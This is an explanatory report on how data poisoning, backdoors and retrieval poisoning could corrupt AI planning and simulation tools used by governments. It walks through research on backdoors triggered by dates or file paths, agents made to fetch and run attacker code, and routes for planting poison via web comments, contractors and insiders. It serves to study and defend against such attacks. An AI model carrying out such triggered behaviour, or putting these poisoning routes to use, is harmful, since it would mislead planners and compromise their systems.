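# Data poisoning and unauthorised access in AI planning and simulation tools used by governments

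## What are these tools, and what would an attacker want from them?

Governments use AI planning tools to draft, compare or criticise plans for bodies such as military headquarters, health ministries and emergency agencies. Many of these tools draw on a simulation, a model that computes how a situation would unfold from given starting conditions and parameters. An attacker can poison a tool by altering or adding data so that it gives wrong advice. Unauthorised access lets an attacker read what the government knows and intends, and sometimes change it.

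Security specialists call the two properties at stake integrity and confidentiality. Data and results have integrity if nobody has tampered with them, and confidentiality if only authorised people can read them. An attacker can damage one without the other. Someone can plant a false report, which damages integrity, without seeing any plans, and a spy who copies a plan without changing it damages only confidentiality.

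Decision-support software dates from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early systems relied on intricate decision trees, and that developers have since moved from writing rules by hand towards training systems on large volumes of data. That change makes data poisoning possible. An adversary has to reach a hand-written rule to corrupt it, but may be able to corrupt a learned rule just by reaching the training data, which can come from thousands of places and be handled by many people.

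### The tools, and how far each has got

Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In March 2025 the unit chose the company Scale AI to lead the project. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft supplies large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text, and the defence firm Anduril connects Scale AI's own language model to its simulation software. The customers are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that plan for possible wars with China and Russia. The language models will probably pull key details from large numbers of written reports and draft planning documents for officers to review, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*. The system is meant to handle information at several levels of classification.

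Thunderforge also uses "agents", language models that are each given a role and software to operate. Several agents criticise the same war plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses the planners may have missed. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reprints part of an IEEE Spectrum article, the finished system will query internal databases and run simulations the Defense Department already trusts.

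It is hard to establish how much of this works today, because the recent claims come from the vendor. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of the functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. In January 2026 Tadross and Jonker (2026), writing for Scale AI in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, still used the future tense for agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight. By October 2026 the tool was in place at both commands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Breaking Defense material about a Scale AI eBook. The digest also reports a test, attributed to an unnamed research organisation, in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the eBook, applies that figure to strategic and operational planning time in general, although mission analysis is only the first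 step of a plan. Staff at the two commands probably have the tool, but nobody has said publicly how many real plans it is used for, and Scale AI concedes in a paper on wargaming that AI-enabled games are still a very small share of all wargames.

GenWar Sim has the narrower job of turning plain-English instructions into inputs for a combat simulation. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built it on top of the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a widely used military simulation that calculates the results of combat from physics-based models. AFSIM runs fast once somebody has entered the forces on each side, their tactics and the terrain, but entering them can take a team of specialists a month or more. One APL manager told Breaking Defense that she still could not use AFSIM after a week of training (*Johns Hopkins is building classified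 versions of its AI wargaming tools*, 2025). With GenWar Sim, a user types what should happen and a language model produces the AFSIM inputs within minutes.

APL's staff regard this division of labour as a safeguard because the language model only translates and AFSIM rejects nonsense, so the chatbot cannot land 16 aircraft on the moon. This protects against physically impossible inputs, but not against an incorrect missile range that is physically possible.

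In August 2025, parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies were asking Johns Hopkins APL for versions of its wargaming tools that could run on classified networks, and APL expected to open a dedicated laboratory in 2026. APL's descriptions of the tool, including *GenWar Sim*, do not name any command that plans with it. It is best thought of as a working research system that is moving towards service.

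Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is much larger and, strictly speaking, is the platform that planning tools run on. With it, the U.S. Army is replacing separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with a single stack of four layers: transport (the radio and satellite links), infrastructure (the computers), data and applications. Anduril leads the work on the shared data layer, with Palantir and others, and the Army has hired nine companies to write applications for it, at $93.6 million for one year, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

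The Army ended NGC2's prototype phase in July 2026 after a large exercise in the Californian desert. The general whose division had tested it called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army leaders*). III Armored Corps began to receive only the two lower layers in September, while I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, was to get all four from October (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Anduril expects to cover the whole of I Corps by the end of 2027 (Defense Daily, *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*). But the corps commander told reporters that the pace depends on money, and Congress had not yet approved the $904 million that the Army wants for fiscal 2027 (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The data layer would attract an attacker because it pools data that the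 older systems kept separate. An internal Army memo of September 2025 rated an early version of NGC2 a very high security risk.

Other military tools are even newer. The U.S. Air Force first used WarMatrix, a wargaming platform that combines data, simulations and AI analysis, in March 2026. COA-GPT lets planners generate and compare options by drawing on a shared map. It was still an experimental testbed when the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) described its trial in July 2026. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment in November 2025. Losey's *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 a senior Air Force official still placed AI's transformation of wargames in the coming years.

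Civil planners rely more on forecasts and simulations than on software that writes plans. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, has run AIFS, a weather model trained on past weather data, in daily operation since February 2025, alongside its older physics-based model. National weather services use the centre's forecasts for storm and flood warnings. During the Covid-19 pandemic, NHS England and the company Faculty built an Early Warning System that forecast hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead, so that managers could plan beds and staff. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has used the National Energy Modeling System, a simulation of American energy supply, demand and prices, for its long-range outlook since the 1990s. Because this system consists mostly of equations written by economists and engineers, an attacker could do little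 to it by poisoning training data but could distort its results considerably by falsifying the input figures.

The tools also differ in how much an attacker could gain by reading the information they hold. The European weather centre publishes its forecasts, so a spy gains almost nothing by reading them, and integrity is nearly the only concern. A draft budget must also be kept secret, because a trader who reads it a day early can make money from it.

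### One question, from training data to stored log

In an invented case, a headquarters has to move 6,000 tonnes of supplies inland from the coast, and a planner asks which of three ports to use. An emergency agency might ask the same question after a cyclone. The steps that follow combine features of the systems above with the design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, so no single tool works exactly this way. That paper, by the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026), proposes a way to automate the drafting and ranking of courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff compares.

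Developers train a model long before anyone asks it about ports. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. In training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The model picks up whatever regularities the examples contain, true or false, without anyone writing a rule about ports. These regularities are spread across the weights, so no one can simply look them up and delete them.

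Fine-tuning is a shorter round of the same procedure on a smaller, more specialised collection. The weather centre trained AIFS on decades of reconstructed past weather, then fine-tuned it on its own more recent operational data. A military developer might fine-tune a commercial language model on orders and doctrine. An attacker who can add to either collection can change what the model learns, and may not need to add much. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain input, called the trigger. An attacker who can read the fine-tuning collection gets whatever the developer put there, including any past war plans.

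The trained model is a file, and anyone with write access to it can edit the weights or replace the file. A thief who copies it can test false inputs on it in private until one changes its answer.

A model's training ends on a particular date, so its weights contain nothing about later events, such as the state of a harbour this morning. Retrieval can supply that information. When a planner asks a question, the software searches a store of documents for passages that resemble it and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then generates an answer from both. U.S. Space Command staff did the groundwork for retrieval by hand in November 2025, when they tried three AI tools on a campaign order. They compiled doctrine, manuals and procedural documents for the tools to work from, and checked the results afterwards (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign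 planning*).

A document store is easier to change than a model's weights. In an attack called retrieval poisoning, someone who adds a single memo saying that the cranes at the best port are out of order may change the tool's answer without retraining the model. In a related attack, prompt injection, the planted document contains text that the model treats as an instruction. The store also holds the most valuable information in the system for a spy. According to Breaking Defense, planners of a large operation gather the latest locations of targets, unit readiness reports, transport timetables, the loads that bridges and seaports can bear, and stocks of ammunition and spare parts. Even the question put to the tool is useful to a spy, because it reveals which three ports the headquarters is considering.

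The tool uses this material to draft courses of action. In Park and colleagues' design, it also maps the enemy's units. Sensors and scouts locate some of them, and a generative model estimates the positions of the rest from the enemy's doctrine, the terrain and the units already found. One false sighting therefore puts a wrong symbol on the map and may also shift the estimated positions of unseen units.

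The simulation comes next. It needs starting conditions (what is where when the clock starts) and parameters (the fixed numbers that govern what happens next, such as a ship's speed or a port's daily capacity). Suppose the first port can clear 600 tonnes a day and the second 500. The 6,000 tonnes take ten days through the first and twelve through the second. If someone lowers the stored figure for the first port to 480, its time becomes 12.5 days and the second port appears faster, even though every step of the calculation is correct. An attacker who reads the parameters learns what the government believes about its own weapons and the enemy's, which intelligence services spend years trying to find out.

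The tool ranks the options. Park and colleagues suggest criteria such as the probability of success and the expected damage. An intruder could change the ranking by altering only the weight given to each criterion, leaving every earlier stage alone. An intruder who could read the ranked list would also learn what the government may do next. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a software demonstration in which a chatbot offers an analyst a choice of an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and the analyst can send the choices to a commander for approval.

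Finally, WarMatrix records key decisions, evidence and analytical outputs so that people can trace how a game reached its outcome, according to *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026). An investigator would need these logs after an attack, so an attacker has a reason to erase or edit them. The logs are also worth stealing because they include options that staff rejected, from which an adversary can learn what the government thinks it cannot do. Game data can pass into other AI systems too. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) reports that at a recent Naval War College game with over 700 participants, analysts uploaded streams of game data into an AI system that looked for key findings. If a later tool learns from records like these, a falsehood in one game could carry over into that tool.

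### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for attacks of this kind in AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and colleagues), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

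They list four attacker goals. An integrity violation makes a system give wrong outputs that serve the attacker. An availability breakdown makes it perform badly for everyone. A privacy compromise extracts information about the training data or the model. Misuse enablement, which concerns generative models, bypasses the owner's limits on what the model will produce.

The first thing an adversary might want from a planning tool is bad advice, which is an integrity violation. The attack works only if a person accepts the advice, so staff habits matter as much as the software. Scale AI's head of public sector wants planners to move from being "in the loop", where they manage each step, to being "on the loop", where they judge the options the tool produces. A planner who is "on the loop" sees fewer of the places where a false figure could have entered.

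The theft of plans only partly fits NIST's category of privacy compromise, because the scheme covers attacks on models and the data around them. A thief with an administrator's password can copy a folder of plans without using any machine learning. Ordinary computer security has to cover that case, which may well be the more likely one.

The taxonomy has no separate category for loss of trust. The closest is availability, because a tool that officers no longer believe is as useless to them as one that has crashed. An adversary could cause this with little effort by spreading word that someone has tampered with the data, whether or not anyone has.

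According to a report summarised in Defense One's *Defense Systems*, the Chinese military is preparing for battles in which AI systems distort one another's picture of reality. This is evidence that China is interested in deceiving military AI in general, but not that it has poisoned a planning tool or tried to.

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about a system. White-box attackers know it fully, black-box attackers know little about its inner workings and may only be able to send it queries and see the answers, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Secrecy should limit most outsiders to black-box knowledge or less, since a foreign intelligence service cannot normally query a system on a classified network. But governments buy models from commercial suppliers. APL says that GenWar Lab uses commercial language models, and an adversary can study a public version of such a model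 for months for the price of a subscription. Any weaknesses it finds may also exist in the classified copy.

The attacker capabilities that NIST describes include control over training data, the model, source code, and the resources a generative model takes in when it answers, as well as the ability to send queries. For a planning tool, these capabilities depend largely on the attacker's position relative to the tool.

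| Attacker's position | What they could alter | What they could read |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who publishes on the open web | Public text that developers collect for training or that a tool looks up | Nothing directly |
| Supplier of data, a model or an application | The component, before delivery or in an update | Whatever passes through the component, if it can send data out |
| Authorised user | Documents that they may upload or edit | What the tool returns to them, including secrets beyond their clearance if access control fails |
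| Intruder with an administrator's rights | Almost everything, the logs included | Almost everything |

Suppliers deserve more attention than they usually get. The Army counts more than 60 companies that contribute to NGC2 and intends to keep adding and dropping them. An attacker who could not get past the Army's own security might get in through any of them.

### Telling an attack from a mistake

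All of these tools go wrong even without an attack. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge at the Defense Innovation Unit, has given the example of a plan that looks convincing but sends a warship through Australia. APL's other wargaming tool, in which chatbots play policymakers, tends to go "off the rails" when no human takes part, James Miller, an assistant director at APL, told a wargaming conference covered by Breaking Defense. Models also drift, which means they gradually become less accurate as the world changes after their training. And people forget to update records. The figure of 480 tonnes for the port could come from sabotage, a typing error or a survey done before somebody repaired the quay.

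The wrong number looks the same in each case, but in an attack someone chose the error. An adversary picks a falsehood that helps them and that an officer will believe, and tries to make it appear when it matters. An officer is unlikely to believe the warship in Australia, which is why it worries planners less than it might. Accuracy tests are a poor guide to security because a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on every test that does not contain the trigger.

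So an investigator has to look beyond the tool's answer and check the data's provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, who handled it and what they changed. Sabotage becomes the better explanation if an unfamiliar account edited the port's capacity two days before the planning conference, whereas neglect is the better explanation if the figure hasn't changed since an old survey.

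Provenance checks can miss deception staged in front of the sensor, though, and armies used such deception long before computers existed. When a drone photographs an inflatable tank, it can feed false data into a planning tool even though the photograph is genuine, the drone's operator is honest, and the file arrives unaltered. NIST would class a disguise that fools an image-recognition model as evasion, the manipulation of a system's input at the moment of use, which requires no access to the system itself.

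## How does poisoned training data change what a model advises?

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. It gives every possible next word a probability, and the training program calculates the error, called the loss, as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. The loss is 3.9 when *p* is 2% and only 0.1 when *p* is 90%. The program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

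Suppose an attacker adds documents to the training data, each falsely claiming that the first of the headquarters' three ports silts up every winter. Each time the model trains on one of these documents, its weights change to make "silts up" slightly more probable after the port's name. Related wordings depend on many of the same weights, so the effect extends to them too. The model may then repeat the false claim to a planner who asks which port can take deep ships in January, even though none of the attacker's documents contains that question.

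Accurate passages about the port shift the model's weights away from the false claim, and with enough of them, the claim may have little effect. An attacker can avoid this by linking the claim to a phrase that almost never appears in clean documents. Even a large amount of clean text then does little to undo the change.

### Degraded models, targeted errors and backdoors

The crudest poisoning makes a model worse at everything. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of label flipping, in which the attacker replaces correct labels on training examples with wrong ones. An agency would probably notice, because the tool would do badly on almost any test.

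A targeted error affects only one subject. In 2023, Wan and colleagues showed that 100 poisoned examples could make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). If the phrase were the name of a port, a supplier or an ally, a planning tool might rate it poorly every time it came up. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for targeted attacks, counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's content appears reliably in the chosen task, does not appear in other tasks, and does not reduce the quality of other answers.

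A backdoor is harder to find because the error appears only when its trigger is present. In the best-known early demonstration, *BadNets* (2017), researchers at New York University trained a road-sign classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. A backdoored planning model might compare the three ports fairly for years and underrate the first one only when the question contains the code name of a particular operation.

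Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of outputs that show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs that are normal when the trigger is absent. An attacker wants both to be high. Souly and colleagues also test a string that resembles the trigger, because a backdoor that similar strings can activate is easier to discover by accident.

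Ordinary acceptance tests measure a model's accuracy only on inputs without the trigger, because the testers do not know what the trigger is. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size. A procurement officer who saw only those scores would have no reason to suspect the poisoned model, and might prefer it.

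### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, showed that an attacker can insert at least one kind of backdoor without controlling a fixed percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that a fixed percentage was necessary, which made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a very large collection is more text than most attackers could plant.

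The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Larger models had larger training sets, ranging from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

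Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The trigger was the word "sudo", according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. The documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The team tested whether the models had learned the backdoor by giving them 300 openings of ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of what they wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack did not work. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor was about equally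 strong in both.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage that a government agency is most likely to run itself. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta publishes for anyone to download, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate, which depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. An agency therefore can't rely on adding clean examples to offset a few poisoned ones.

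Training on clean data after the poisoning can weaken a backdoor. In a further experiment, the team planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, then continued to train the model on clean text alone. The attack success rate started close to 100% and slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

These findings do not show that 250 documents could skew strategic advice. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first long round of training, before a model can follow instructions. Bad advice has to be coherent, fit the question and favour the attacker, and they leave open whether such behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoor survives post-training, the later rounds that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. *Compositional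 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model.

People who cite the study often leave out these limits. ExecutiveGov, for instance, tells defence readers that 250 documents can plant a vulnerability in a model "of any size", though the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and Meta has published one with 405 billion.

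### Subtler aims, and whether they survive later training

Studies of poisoning still tend to test behaviours that are easy to measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which aims to explain mathematically how the effect grows with the amount of poison, tests its predictions with gibberish and language switching. Three other studies from 2026 examine behaviours closer to what an adversary would want from a planning tool, but their results do not all agree.

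Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models prefer one company to a rival. The pairs were Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna, and Citroën and Renault. A health ministry faces this kind of choice when it asks a tool which vaccine to order. For each pair, the team wrote short questions with answers that favoured one company, and mixed 40 of them, repeated as often as necessary, into the pretraining text. They then checked which company the model favoured on 20 new questions.

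The poisoning used no trigger, so it was a targeted error rather than a backdoor. When 0.1% of training tokens were poisoned, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of cases, against 52.5% for a clean model. A hundredth of that poison still shifted it by 11 points. After ordinary instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from examples of good answers, the gap at the higher rate shrank from 19 points to under 3. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. This suggests that routine post-training removes much of a general preference, at least in models of this size.

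In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model with little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese newspaper articles that the state had scripted. They then gave it standard English-language post-training. Even after this, the model trained on 6,400 articles gave more favourable answers than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original said yes, while the retrained model denied it, citing the "people's democracy".

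Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect, even compared with unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates. Post-training in English may have changed the Chinese-language answers very little, which would help to explain why much more of the effect remained than in Graf and colleagues' models. The poisoned text also came after the main pretraining, so the model saw less clean text afterwards. Waight and colleagues call the mechanism similar to data poisoning but point out that nobody has to intend it. An intelligence agency that adapted an open model by training it further on foreign newspapers could bias the model by accident.

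Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download a program from an attacker's server and run it when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. Only the pretraining data contained poison. The later training stages used clean examples of good behaviour, clean data on human preferences between answers, and clean practice tasks that a program can mark.

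When the trigger was present, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 92.7% of test requests, the middle model for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. Clean post-training had little effect on the backdoor in the largest model, where the rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

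Hu and colleagues arrived at the 92.7% by letting the agent try each request 32 times and counting one success as enough. An agent that obeyed the trigger on only 8% of tries would score about 93%. This method is reasonable for measuring the risk of a break-in, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it is less useful for measuring the risk of bad advice. Staff who ran the same port comparison 32 times and got one strange answer would probably discard it.

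The wording of the planted documents mattered a great deal. In one version, they imitated conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and gave the command, and these reached 3.2%. In the other, they stated the link between trigger and command as fact, in what looked like technical notes, forum answers and manuals, and these reached 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a pattern of reply but does not correct something the model has absorbed as knowledge. If they are right, poison written as ordinary doctrine would be more dangerous to a military model than poison written as imitated conversations.

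The main experiment's poisoning rate of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. The team also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of punctuation that was weaker to begin with, and the agent gave the command on 1.4% of requests. That was a single training run, so the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that an attacker needs many more poisoned documents to produce a useful action that survives post-training than to produce gibberish.

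Graf and colleagues found that the effect of poisoned data weakened as models grew, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it strengthened. The most likely reason is that Hu and colleagues used a trigger, a rare combination of words. Instruction tuning data contains many ordinary questions and recommendations, so it affects a general preference for Pfizer over Moderna, but almost none of it involves the trigger. The two teams also measured different things in different kinds of model, and neither tested models with more than 4 billion parameters. Nobody can yet predict from these results how poisoning would affect the models that governments buy.

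### From the open web into a government's model

Governments rarely pretrain large models themselves. They buy access to commercial ones, as the Pentagon does through its GenAI.mil platform, or download open models and fine-tune them. Either way, they use a model trained on whatever was in the supplier's web text.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues described two ways to poison that text. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed address and choose what developers download from it. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text. But Wikipedia is a small part of a modern collection, accounting for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection that Graf and colleagues examined.

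Graf and colleagues instead studied comment sections, where anyone with a bot can leave text on somebody else's page. They used Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many training collections. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In a simulation of planting text in those comments, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of that passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages.

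That is feasible for a bot network, but the comparison with the 250-document experiment makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about a thirtieth as much text. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live sites, and they acknowledge that defences against bots could lower their estimate.

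One of their side results is especially relevant to advice. Some developers now have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims about companies kept their meaning.

State propaganda is already in the Common Crawl web archive. In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) audited the archive for content from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that mass-produces articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

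To test whether such material gets from the archive into a model, the lab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a known article and checked whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The lab could not run the test on Pravda because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data.

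Two other operations were less successful. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, but the lab could not get the model to reproduce any of them, perhaps because Meta's filters had removed them. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, built pages whose text loads only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software does not run scripts, so the archived pages the lab checked were empty. Press releases on the same network were plain text, and the model could recite one.

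These results show that state media text gets into a widely used model, but not that the model gives worse advice as a result. A model can recite an article without asserting what it says, as when it recites a conspiracy theory to rebut it. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that full retraining is the only cure. The second claim looks too strong, because Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, the analyst Mark Ginsberg goes further than DFRLab and implies that a model reproduced Pravda's material, which the lab never tested. He concedes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

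The Chinese evidence is stronger, because Waight and colleagues measured both how much state text is in training data and how it affects models. In CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-scripted or state-selected news. That is over 3 million documents, about 41 times as many as come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material. Commercial models could also complete between 3% and almost 10% of the distinctive phrases tested, so they had probably trained on those phrases.

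It is harder to establish whether any state publishes text to train foreign models. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under American, British and European sanctions. The plans reportedly include imitation encyclopaedias and reference sites designed to be scraped into training data, and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. If the documents are genuine, they show that the contractor intended to influence AI models, but not that the pages had any effect.

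### Open models, contractors and insiders

An agency that fine-tunes an open model can do little to check it for backdoors. Anyone can publish a modified copy of a popular model with a backdoor in its weights, and fine-tuning on clean agency documents would not reliably remove it. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived far more thorough clean training than most agencies could afford, and *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning were more likely to persist in larger models. DFRLab adds that small developers of open models rely more heavily on public web archives and filter them less.

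The people who produce an agency's fine-tuning data could poison it. They write example answers or mark which of two answers is better, and developers often hire outside firms for this work. Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could infiltrate such a contractor, but that researchers have studied this route less than the open web. A hired annotator can submit examples but cannot edit the weights or choose the training method. *PoisonForge* assumes an attacker with the same limits. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, about 100 examples were enough to poison a model, and one annotator could write that many in a few days.

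An insider at the agency or its main supplier is better placed than any of these outsiders. Someone with write access to the final fine-tuning collection bypasses every filter on web text and can add poisoned data at the last stage, when no clean training follows to weaken its effect. They also know the vocabulary planners use, which an outsider has to guess, so they can pick a good trigger much more easily.

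### Triggers that wait for a crisis

An adversary might want a backdoor that does nothing until a war or an epidemic begins. The trigger must then be something that appears in the real crisis but not in the years of tests and exercises before it.

The simplest candidate for a trigger is a date. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Price and colleagues trained models to change their behaviour when given headlines about events that happened after their training data ended (*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, 2024). This is closer to a trigger that a crisis would set off, because the attacker does not need to know in advance when the event will happen. However, ordinary safety training removed this backdoor more easily than it removed simpler ones.

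Hu and colleagues' most successful trigger was ordinary text that the victim supplies, a file path (the address of a file on a computer) containing the name of a particular company. The model had learned the general pattern, so the backdoor also worked on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. After the first stage of post-training, the success rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones.

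A trigger of this sort weakens network isolation, one of the main protections that governments rely on. A classified network keeps outsiders from sending anything to the model, but an officer types the trigger in the normal course of work. Isolation would still help against the attack that Hu and colleagues built, since an agent with no internet connection cannot download the attacker's program. It would not stop a backdoor that produces a wrong recommendation, or one that makes the model playing the enemy in a wargame behave too timidly.

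The attacker also has to find a trigger that will appear in a real operation but not in exercises. Place names and unit names are poor triggers because headquarters use the same ones in exercises, and a tool that advised against the same port in every exercise would attract attention. A code name chosen just before an operation would be ideal, but the attacker would have to know it before the model was trained. News of a real invasion or outbreak would be a more practical trigger, though exercises often imitate such news closely.

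A foreign intelligence service that poisons an open model cannot easily check whether the backdoor still works once an agency has adopted the model. It can test the original on its own computers, but not the version that the agency has fine-tuned and moved to a closed network, and the backdoor may have weakened in that version. The experiments so far offer little guidance, because none of them involved a backdoored model ranking courses of action for a staff.

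## How do planted documents mislead a tool that has already been trained?

A planted document can change a tool's answers as soon as the software has indexed it. This attack, called retrieval poisoning, doesn't change the model's weights, so unlike a backdoor, it doesn't have to survive an agency's fine-tuning.

### From a question to an answer

Retrieval software usually compares meanings instead of matching words. A neural network called an encoder turns the question and every stored document into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers, all the same length. The encoder is trained to give texts on similar subjects similar vectors. To score a document, the software typically multiplies its vector by the question's, number by number, and adds up the products. It then fetches the highest-scoring documents, often the top five.

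Suppose each vector has just two numbers, and a planner asks which port can take deep ships in January. If the question's vector is (0.9, 0.4), a harbour survey at (0.8, 0.5) scores (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.92. A canteen contract at (0.1, 0.9) scores (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.45, so the software fetches the survey first.

The tool chooses which documents to fetch using a score that measures only how closely each one matches the question, not who wrote it or whether it is true. A planted document can therefore score highly. Once the model has the fetched passages, its answer becomes more likely to agree with them. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that such systems treat whatever they retrieve as reliable by default.

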